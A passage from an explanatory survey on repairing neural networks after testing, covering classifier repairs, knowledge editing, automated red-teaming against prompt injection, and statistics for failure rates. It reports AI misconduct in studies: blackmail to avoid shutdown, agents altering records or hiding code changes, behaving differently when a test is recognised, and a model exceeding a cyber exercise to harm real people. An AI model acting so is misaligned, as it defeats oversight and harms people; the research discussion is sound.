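A value of 0 means that the network makes both kinds of error equally often for both groups. Most repairs barely changed this measure. The best method was INNER, which identifies neurons that behave abnormally on failures and trains them to behave as they do on correct inputs. It reduced the measure by 34% on UTKFace and 8% on CIFAR10S. The worst was 3M, which increased it by 44%.

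The absolute changes are less dramatic than these percentages suggest. On UTKFace, INNER lowered the gap from about 0.020 to 0.013. With fewer than 2,000 test faces, a few different predictions could produce a change of that size. The gap on CIFAR10S was much larger, and INNER reduced it only from about 0.32 to 0.29. Although INNER improved fairness the most, it also turned correct predictions into wrong ones for 9.6% of all CIFAR10S test images, or about 960.

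### Negative flips

Methods that corrected more failures usually also caused more negative flips, which are inputs that the original model handled correctly but the repaired model gets wrong. Among whole-model methods, DeepRepair had an average negative flip rate of 0.48% and Apricot 2.25%. Arachne also averaged 0.48%, much lower than I-REPAIR.

As with NeuRecover, low rates may only reflect smaller repairs, because the researchers did not compare methods at settings that correct the same number of failures. They sorted the methods into performance groups for accuracy, repair rate, robustness, fairness, negative flips and running time, and no method was in the top group for all six.

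### Letting the old and repaired networks vote

One way to reduce this damage is to keep the original network and combine its answers with those of the repaired one. Soft voting averages the two networks' probabilities for each label and picks the label with the highest average. In this invented example with two labels, "stop" and "speed limit", each number is the probability given to the right label.

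| Sign | Original network | Repaired network | Average | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, broken by the repair | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Correct again |
| Stop, narrowly wrong before | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.625 | Stays corrected |
| Stop, confidently wrong before | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 | Wrong again |

Voting works well when the original network was confident about its correct answers and unsure about its mistakes. It undoes the repair when that network was confidently wrong, and developers may most want to correct those failures.

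The *Comprehensive Study* tried soft voting and four alternatives. One is hard voting, where each network casts one vote and the more confident network's answer is used if they disagree. The other three also account for how reliable each network's confidence is. One of these adds noise to the image and another switches off random neurons, and both measure how much the answer changes. The third rescales the confidences using labelled images.

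The researchers applied these methods to five repaired networks and present the results for one, the UTKFace network repaired with Apricot, as typical. Negative flips, unfairness and attack success all fell, while accuracy remained fairly high. The researchers do not say how many of Apricot's corrections remained after the vote, and they describe voting as treating the symptoms. The system also has to run two networks for every image, which roughly doubles the computation.

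Research on replacing old networks with new ones gives further reason to expect some benefit from letting an original network vote with its repaired version. Yan and colleagues combined several copies of the old network and several copies of the new one, and found that negative flips fell faster than the average error as they added copies. Their setup is different, but the likely reason is similar. A single network's answers on borderline images depend partly on chance, and averaging reduces this effect.

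*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports the same benefit for language classifiers. When the old and new classifiers were built on the same pretrained model, combining networks reduced new errors more than distillation, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs. Distillation worked better when the two were built on different pretrained models. A repaired network usually has the same design and most of the same weights as the original, so it resembles the first case.

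Developers can also try to prevent new errors while training a network. Yu, Wang and colleagues present FeaProtect, which does this for networks that change from one version to the next. They report that it reduced new errors by 51% to 56% more than other methods that act during training. Applying a method such as voting after training reduced them further.

Voting might also combine two repairs. The *Comprehensive Study* found that HybridRepair and Apricot corrected largely different images, and it suggests merging their outputs but did not test this. Each repaired network would also introduce its own errors, so voting would help only if it removed more of these new errors than it lost corrections.

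### Failures that share no cause

All the failures in the study are ordinary test images that the networks got wrong, and none came from a test generator. This puts some methods at a disadvantage. DeepRepair, for example, copies the visual style of the failures onto training images, which makes sense if the failures are all foggy but much less if they have nothing in common.

The study's results apply most directly to a developer who collects errors from normal use and hopes to correct others like them. A developer with several hundred failures from one generator might not see such low repair rates, because those failures are likely to be more alike and may be easier to correct as a group. The study didn't test whether a repair made with generated failures would help on ordinary photographs. All five networks classify images, and the researchers leave other tasks, including language, for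 future work.

### Why developers rarely use these methods

According to the *Comprehensive Study*, many repair methods remain underused in industry. It measures how widely each method works, how much it corrects, what it damages and how long it takes, because its researchers regard these as industry's main concerns. Some of them had previously interviewed 22 developers from different fields about how they test networks that keep changing (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*). The developers found this testing difficult and wanted more support.

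The study's results give developers reason to hesitate before using a repair method, which may not run on their network, may do more harm than good, or may take a long time. On a machine with two graphics cards, Apricot needed 227 hours (more than nine days) for the CIFAR10 network, and Editable Training needed 323 hours for CIFAR10S. Arachne took 19 minutes on CIFAR10, and 3M took under a minute. On ImageNet, the times ranged from about two hours for INNER to six days for I-REPAIR.

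Many practitioners may never weigh these drawbacks. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 machine learning practitioners from companies and public organisations, all with at least three years' experience. They asked each one whether to deploy a hypothetical image model or deal with its failures first. Most did not know the research on debugging such models, which includes methods like MODE. They also overlooked some kinds of failure and had no standard way to decide when a model was ready. A higher repair rate would not by itself persuade people who have never heard of the method, but clearer guidance might.

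People who do know about such tools may still distrust them. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four academic researchers with practical experience of maintaining networks. One thought a tool that tests, debugs and repairs a network would be hard to maintain as the data changed. Another objected that the more an integrated tool does, the more assumptions it needs, and the sooner one of them will fail. Four academics can't represent industry, but their worry has some support from the *Comprehensive Study*, where ten of the 80 combinations failed because the network or data did not meet a method's requirements.

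The second of these researchers had once repaired a network without any special method. The network was especially inaccurate at identifying names that sounded like they came from a particular ethnic group, so the researcher searched for additional datasets with many such names and retrained it on them. This required no access to individual neurons and no new software, and the researcher could explain to a colleague why it ought to work.

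## Repairing language models on the failures that tests found

A language model has no fixed list of labels and differs from a classifier in ways that affect every step of a repair. It calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text and repeats, so one answer can take hundreds of predictions. A failure is an answer that somebody judges false, insulting, dangerous or otherwise unwanted. People judge slowly, so developers often use a second model as the oracle. That model's mistakes get into the repair set, just as wrong labels on generated images do.

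People can ask the same question in many ways. A repair is overfitted if it corrects the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" but not to "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"

Language models are also harder to repair because of their size. Llama-3-8b, which is small by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many weights as the Fashion-MNIST classifier that Arachne repaired. Larger networks were already harder to repair in the *Comprehensive Study*, and a search like Arachne's takes far longer when every test requires generating text.

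### Editing one fact

Weight editing changes a small part of a language model to correct one fact. It resembles Arachne's weight patches, but many editing methods calculate the new values instead of searching for them. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. ROME, a well-known method from 2022, first locates the fact in this stack. Its developers garbled the subject's name so that the model lost the right answer, then restored the network's original activity one point at a time. If restoring a layer's activity brings the answer back, that layer probably carries the fact.

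ROME then changes one grid of weights in a feed-forward part. The numbers that enter the grid, called the key, represent the subject, and the numbers that leave it help to produce the answer. For a single row of the grid, a simplified version of the calculation is:

new row = old row + (wanted output − old output) × key ÷ (sum of the key's squared entries)

Suppose the row is (0.2, 0.5) and the key for Grete Stern is (2, 1). The output is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9, but it should be 1.9 for the correct answer. The formula adds (0.4, 0.2), which makes the row (0.6, 0.7) and the output 1.9. For another person, with the key (1, −2), the output stays at −0.8. For a third, with the key (2, 0), it rises from 0.4 to 1.2, although the edit was meant only for Grete Stern.

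An edit therefore also changes the output for similar keys. This helps when a rephrased question produces a similar key, but it does harm when an unrelated fact produces one. ROME's full formula uses statistics from ordinary text to limit the effect on common keys.

Researchers usually test an edit for reliability, generalisation and locality. An edit is reliable if the model now gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. It generalises if the model also gives that answer when the question is rephrased, and it is local if the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Reliability corresponds to the repair rate on the repair set, and generalisation to the repair rate on unseen failures of the same kind. Locality serves the same purpose as the break rate.

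### Editing under realistic conditions

Published reliability scores are often close to perfect. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models also answer correctly in ordinary use. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and used only questions that the unedited model had got wrong. They tried six editing methods on three models with seven to eight billion weights, starting from the original model for every edit. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual test conditions.

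Most of the difference comes from how the usual tests work. They give the model the question without instructions. They also use teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the correct answer's earlier tokens instead of its own. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert", the test replaces this with "Wilhelm" and the model predicts the next token from there. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer and give partial credit for matching tokens.

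Yang and colleagues measured each of these effects on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above and adds one more.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| With task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
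| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Letting the model decide when to stop had a large effect on every method that still worked at that point. Edited models often gave the right answer, then went on to repeat it or add something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A strict judge may count harmless repetition as an error, but a user would also notice that something was wrong with the model.

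Rephrasing the question lowered the average success across methods from 38.9% to 35.1% on QAEdit, and from 55.7% to 28.3% on CounterFact, an older benchmark. Success also varied widely between methods. On QAEdit, ROME corrected 56% to 69% of the errors, depending on the model, while GRACE corrected less than 2%.

### Damage from successive edits

A developer will usually have more than one fact to correct. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, success under realistic conditions, averaged across methods, fell to about 9%. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. But FT-M left only about 9% of unrelated answers unchanged. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate module, left all of them unchanged but corrected only about 2% of the errors. REASSURE showed the same pattern on images.

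Later edits also undid earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20. The first batch's success rate started high but dropped sharply as they added the others. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in one calculation, which requires the developer to know every failure in advance. Even then, its success rate on 1,000 edits stayed below 30%.

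Repeated edits also damage general abilities. *LyapLock* (2025) tested Llama-3 on six language tasks unrelated to the edits. After 2,000 edits, most methods had reduced performance on almost all of the tasks to near zero. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links this collapse to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, along which each matrix amplifies its input most. General abilities depend heavily on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them.

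Several remedies restrict what an edit may change. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes three earlier ones. RECT changes fewer weights, PRUNE limits how unevenly the edited grid amplifies different inputs, and AlphaEdit allows only changes that preserve the outputs for protected keys, such as (1, −2) above. Zhang and colleagues' own method protects the dominant directions, and they report that it preserves general abilities much better in tests of up to 20,000 edits. With LyapLock's method, performance on the six tasks was still good after 10,000 edits. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) is less reassuring. It reports keeping "over 70%" of general abilities, which could still mean losing more than a quarter of them.

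These methods are newer than the six that Yang and colleagues tested, so the 9% figure may no longer apply to the best available editing methods. But GRACE shows that an edit can preserve a model's general abilities without fully repairing the failure, so a developer would still need to check the edited facts in freely generated answers.

### Training only the most responsible block

Many unwanted behaviours, such as writing insults, are not single facts with a known correct answer. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, repaired this kind of behaviour by training one block of a language model at a time. Despite the similar name, their method is separate from Henriksen and colleagues' I-REPAIR for classifiers. At each training step, IRepair:

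1. takes a few prompts with toxic continuations and calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight
2. combines the slopes within each block into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares
3. selects the block with the largest number and freezes the others
4. trains that block to produce non-toxic continuations of the same prompts

The choice of block can change at every step, so the repair can move to another block once training has dealt with the first. A second version adds a penalty when the model's predictions on ordinary text diverge from the original model's.

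Imtiaz and colleagues tested IRepair on two versions of GPT-2 and one of GPT-Neo, with 0.8 to 1.6 billion weights. They trained on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of text from Wikipedia. They tested the models on 1,199 prompts from another collection, chosen because every model in an earlier study had responded to them with toxic text. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. DPO is a widely used method that adjusts all the weights to make good answers more likely relative to bad ones.

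| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| All weights, non-toxic text | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| All weights, non-toxic text, with penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair with penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| IRepair, same block throughout | 40.9 | 18.0 |
| IRepair, smallest slopes instead of largest | 41.1 | 19.2 |

IRepair reduced toxicity the most and did less damage than the methods that train all the weights. The last two rows suggest that it matters both which block is trained and whether that choice can change. Training a single fixed block hardly helped on average, although with the penalty it worked as well as full IRepair on the larger GPT-2.

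The comparison has some weaknesses. Imtiaz and colleagues tuned every method's settings on a small sample that included 50 prompts from the collection used for the test. They trained each model with only one random seed, and results varied a lot between models. For example, training all the weights with the penalty brought toxicity down to 5.2 on the larger GPT-2 but only to 37.9 on GPT-Neo. IRepair chooses blocks by their slopes on toxic text alone, whereas I-REPAIR compares failures with correct inputs, so a block could rank first in IRepair because it matters for all text. Choosing blocks by their slopes on ordinary text would test this.

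GPT-2 dates from 2019, and none of the three models had learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. One of the more likely ways a repair could break a current chatbot is by making it refuse reasonable questions, and measuring perplexity would not detect this.

### Fine-tuning on failures from automated red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. In automated red-teaming, another model generates the test prompts. Developers can then fine-tune the tested model to respond properly to the prompts that caused failures.

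*AutoRed* (2025) describes one such generator and a small repair experiment that fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8b on 2,000 randomly selected prompts from it. The model became much safer on a harder set of prompts from the same generator, which the paper attributes partly to the similar style of the training and test prompts. The share of prompts that caused a failure fell by 25.2% on a set from another source and barely changed on a third set. Repairs of image classifiers followed the same pattern.

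AI companies now use this cycle at a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated red-teaming to find and patch weaknesses in an agent that operates a web browser. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in text the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanied the model in 2026, OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for ways around its safeguards.

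In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI used a red-teaming model in training GPT-5.6. They argue that collections of known attacks are small, so a model trained on them quickly overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They therefore trained the red-teaming model, GPT-Red, against several defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their task. In a controlled experiment with a smaller model, this method made the model more resistant on held-out tests than training against an attacker that did not learn.

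The researchers then included some of GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training and held back others for testing. In one test, they trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held back the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with little supervision.

| Test | Relation to the training attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
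|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attempts to override instructions in a chat | Same generator | 0.05% succeeded |
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | Harder attacks or unfamiliar tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from a public contest | Same generator, new scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest | Different source | None succeeded |

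The 0.05% comes from *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work. The second row shows that many failures remained on harder or less familiar material, so the 0.05% alone would overstate the repair's success. The two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers selected some of the held-out attacks for their strength, and scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100%.

The third row is stronger evidence than most image studies provide, because GPT-Red ran new attacks on the repaired model. People wrote the contest attacks, but they wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed, so these attacks test resistance to old attacks, as the stored adversarial images do in the classifier studies.

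OpenAI reports that the training did not affect the model's other abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests, but it gives no break rate. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways besides its training on GPT-Red's attacks, so comparing the models can't show how much of the improvement came from those attacks.

### Prompts unlike those in the repair data

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between training on test-like prompts and training on something else. The work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier tests had placed models in honeypots, fictional situations that gave them a chance to misbehave. In one, a model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests.

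The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and fine-tuned the model on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried better answers, in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning. They also wrote a very different dataset of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypot tests |
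|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the test, removed only about a third of the failures. Adding the reasons for that behaviour removed most of them. Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit, which covers other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like situations had nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypots but did not reduce it in the audit, so it was an overfitted repair by the definition used for classifiers. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in the audit.

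The advice data differed from the honeypot data in subject, but Claude had also rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour in the honeypots was 19% instead of about 1%. Better answers may therefore explain much of the advice data's advantage in the audit. Rewriting the honeypot answers in the same way would test this.

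The advice dataset did not contain the failures themselves. Neither did a second dataset of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment. The failures were useful mainly for diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so the models had not learned how to behave when they could use tools and act on their own. MODE and HUDD use failures for diagnosis in much the same way.

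Anthropic trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on honeypot-like situations. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic searched more widely and found four other kinds of failure, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person they were dealing with.

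### When the model recognises a test

A language model may detect that a situation looks artificial and behave differently because of it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A road-sign classifier, by contrast, processes a test photograph in the same way as one from a car's camera. Evaluation awareness is a problem for repairs because training can make a model behave well when it detects a test but change its behaviour less the rest of the time.

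In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 20% of situations. After a repair, it does so in 2% of situations that it recognises as tests and 15% of those that it does not. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the developer will measure:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%

The repair seems to have removed five-sixths of the failures, but it has removed only about a quarter of those in ordinary use, where the model rarely treats its input as a likely test. Neither a held-out set nor a second test generator solves this problem, because the model may recognise those tests too.

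Training on honeypots might make the problem worse. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that a model trained on honeypots, or on examples that superficially resemble them, may become better at recognising tests. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.)

The evidence from released models is unclear. According to the system card quoted in the forum post *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on honeypot-like prompts and removed parts of the training that had accidentally encouraged reasoning about tests. Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, though less often than Haiku 4.5, so honeypot training is unlikely to be the only cause of these mentions. More capable models tend to recognise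 tests more often, which could have offset any benefit from leaving the honeypots out.

Awareness of tests also seems to influence newer models more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic measure, based on the model's internal activity, that linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured failure rate for this effect.

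Models can also behave worse when they believe that a situation is a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

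Newer models behaved better in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

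## What passing the tests after a repair can show

A developer who has repaired a network and watched it pass the tests usually wants to claim that the product has become safer. Written out, the argument is:

1. The tests found the failures that matter.
2. The repair removed their cause.
3. The repair broke nothing else.
4. Therefore the system is safer than it was.

Engineers in safety-critical industries call a structured argument of this kind, together with its evidence, a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for "argument defeaters", which are doubts that would undermine a step if justified. Each step above has its own defeaters, and passing every test after the repair resolves only some of them.

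### Evidence for each step

The claim that the tests found the important failures is the hardest to support, because it concerns failures that nobody has seen. A developer can list the conditions in which a mistake would be dangerous and check that the tests covered each one, but the list may be incomplete. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed hazards that the hazard analysis during design had missed. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

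Two test teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many failure conditions neither has found. Suppose the first team finds 12 conditions in which a road-sign classifier fails, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's conditions. If it also found two-thirds of all conditions, there are about 15, of which the teams have found 14. If only 2 were on both lists, the same reasoning would give 60 conditions, of which the teams have found 20. This estimate is usually too low because the same conditions tend to be easy for both teams to find.

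Evidence that a repair removed a cause of failures has to come from failures that were not used to make the repair. Some of these have to be found by another method, because repairs often transfer poorly between test generators. There also have to be enough of them to estimate the repair rate precisely. In the invented example near the start, the repair corrected 12 of 20 held-out stop signs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81% for the true repair rate, so the repair could be mediocre or good.

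To find out what the repair broke, the developer needs many inputs that the old network handled correctly. For a classifier, not every candidate input has to be labelled by hand, because the old and new networks must give different labels to any input the repair broke. The developer can run both networks on a large number of unlabelled photographs and pay people to label only those on which the networks disagree.

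Whether a repair makes the system safer depends on what the corrected failures would have led to. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example of a car that must recognise stop signs. The analysis starts from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. The car sees each sign in many frames, so correcting the frames of a sign that the network missed every time would prevent a missed sign, while correcting scattered frames may not.

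### The failure rate after 1,000 passes

Suppose the repaired network handles 1,000 fresh inputs without a failure. Here "fresh" means that they come from a random draw, independent of each other and of everything the developer did to make the network. If the true failure rate on such inputs is p, the network handles each one correctly with probability 1 − p, so:

probability of 1,000 passes = (1 − p)^1,000 ≤ e^(−1,000p)

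The right-hand side equals 5% when 1,000p = ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, which is about 3, so p is about 0.3%. A network with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean run, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. One failure among the 1,000 inputs would raise this limit to about 0.47%, and two would raise it to about 0.63%. For a clean run, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs, so showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 passes.

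The same calculation works for the break rate if it uses only inputs that the old network got right. Zero breaks in 1,000 such inputs gives an upper limit of 0.3%, which may be too weak. A repair for a failure that occurs in 0.1% of inputs could still break more inputs than it corrects.

A thousand passes on the repair set do not limit how high the network's failure rate on other inputs could be, because a network that had memorised the answers would pass all thousand tests whether it failed on 0.1% or 50% of other inputs.

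Inputs that resemble each other give a weaker limit. Suppose the 1,000 images are altered copies of 50 photographs, and the network gets either all the copies of a photograph right or all of them wrong. The developer then has only 50 independent results, and the limit is about 6%.

### Choosing the best of 20 repairs

Developers often make several candidate repairs and keep the one that does best. Suppose a developer finishes 20 candidates before running any of them on the held-out set, then picks one that passes all 1,000 inputs. Each candidate with a failure rate of p or more has at most an e^(−1,000p) chance of a clean run. The chance that at least one such candidate gets lucky is no more than the sum of these chances, so the developer sets that sum to 5%:

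20 × e^(−1,000p) = 0.05

p = ln(20/0.05) ÷ 1,000 = ln 400 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.6%

The limit for the chosen repair is therefore twice the limit for a single repair. More candidates would raise it only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of their number. With 1,000 candidates, the limit would be about 1%. The limit holds whether or not the candidates resemble each other, because the chance that at least one passes is at most the sum of their separate chances.

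### Why the limit does not apply on the road

These limits apply only to inputs from the source that supplied the test. Neither coverage-guided nor gradient-based generators produce fog, glare and dirty signs as often as a driver meets them. The failure rate in use depends on those proportions:

failure rate in use = sum over all conditions of (share of inputs × failure rate in that condition)

In an invented example, a classifier fails on 0.1% of photographs in conditions that a generator can imitate. It also fails on 40% of photographs taken against a low sun, which the generator cannot imitate and which make up 2% of the photographs taken while driving. The failure rate in use is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 0.9%. This classifier has a better than one-in-three chance of classifying 1,000 fresh generated images without a failure, and the developer would then calculate an upper limit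 of 0.3% on its failure rate. If the generator concentrates on difficult images, the network may instead fail less often in use than in the test.

Many generators search for failures instead of drawing at random from the images they could produce, so the formula does not apply when they find none. The number of failures found also depends heavily on the tool. On adversarially trained networks, Wang and colleagues generated about nine times as many failures with CLOVER as with RobOT.

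Matching the source of the inputs is difficult even for people who try. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same image sources and labelling instructions as the originals. All the classifiers were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 classifier dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its failure rate nearly tripled. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, because they could almost restore the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest images they had collected.

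A random sample of inputs from actual use avoids this problem as long as the conditions of use stay the same. However, the sample needs labels and may not include rare dangers.

### Testing and fixing in rounds

The limit for 20 candidates assumed that the developer made them all before the test. In a cycle of testing and fixing, each new repair depends on the results of the last test, even if no test image enters the training data.

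*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used pure noise to show how reusing a held-out set can make its score misleading. The experiment generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, and put half of them in a held-out set. Because the labels were random, no classifier could average better than 50% on new data. A simulated analyst kept only the numbers that had the same kind of relation to the label in both halves, chose the 500 with the strongest relation, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set but only about 50% on new data. The analyst had used the held-out set to choose the numbers, so it was no longer an independent test.

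Reusing test inputs can do more damage when the developer learns more from each round. Dwork and colleagues show that a developer can count the possible sequences of earlier test results and treat each sequence as if it led to a separate candidate. The table applies this method to ten rounds of testing on the same 1,000 inputs, with no failures in the last round.

| What the developer learns in each round | Limit on the failure rate |
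|---|---|
| Only whether the network passed every input, stopping at the first clean run | 0.53% |
| The number of failures | about 6.5% |
| Which inputs failed | No useful limit |

In the first row, every answer before the last one was "fail", so the developer could have planned all ten repairs in advance, and the limit is ln(10/0.05) ÷ 1,000. In the second row, each of the nine earlier answers could have been any number from 0 to 1,000, which allows far more sequences. In the third row, the developer can train on the failures. These are worst cases, and a developer who makes little use of the answers will do less damage.

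Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, a program that controls the developer's access to the held-out set. The developer submits a measurement, such as a network's accuracy. If the training and held-out results are close, the program returns the training result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it stops responding after a set number of these noisy answers. In the experiment on noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, although with settings less strict than their proof requires.

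### Whether this overfitting happens in practice

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites data analysis competitions run by the company Kaggle, where scores on a reused test set were often clearly better than scores on a set used only once. Reuse seems to have been less of a problem for image benchmarks. Researchers had tuned classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues made new test sets, yet the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed on the new images. Each percentage point gained on the old CIFAR-10 images came with about 1.7 points on the new ones, and each point gained on ImageNet came with 1.1. The later classifiers would have lost their lead on new images if it had come from tuning on the old ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that reuse of the test sets is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

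This is good evidence that researchers can compare whole classifiers on one large test set for years without much harm. It is weaker evidence about repair, for three reasons:

- Researchers who compete on a benchmark mostly see overall scores, whereas a developer who repairs failures often examines them one by one.
- The original CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, but a single misclassification type may supply only 20, and a small set is much easier to overfit.
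- The confidence intervals on the new sets were about one percentage point either way. Overfitting of half a point would hardly matter in a ranking of classifiers but would make a claimed limit of 0.3% meaningless.

### What carries over from ordinary software

Programmers have fixed bugs found by testing for decades, and much of their confidence in a fix comes from reading it and working out which inputs it affects. Reading a patch to a dozen neural network weights doesn't show this, because the patch could affect almost any input. Proofs restore some of that confidence for the input regions they cover.

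Rerunning old tests carries over better from ordinary software to neural networks, but it detects damage more reliably than it confirms a repair. If an input used to pass and now fails, the developer can tell without statistics that the repair caused the failure. A pass is weaker evidence that the repair worked. Wang and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, the test that exposed a fault can later help to validate the fix, but a retrained network may have memorised that test.

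Developers who keep a network's old weights can restore them as soon as a repair causes trouble, just as they can go back to the previous version of ordinary software.

### What assurance guidance requires after a change

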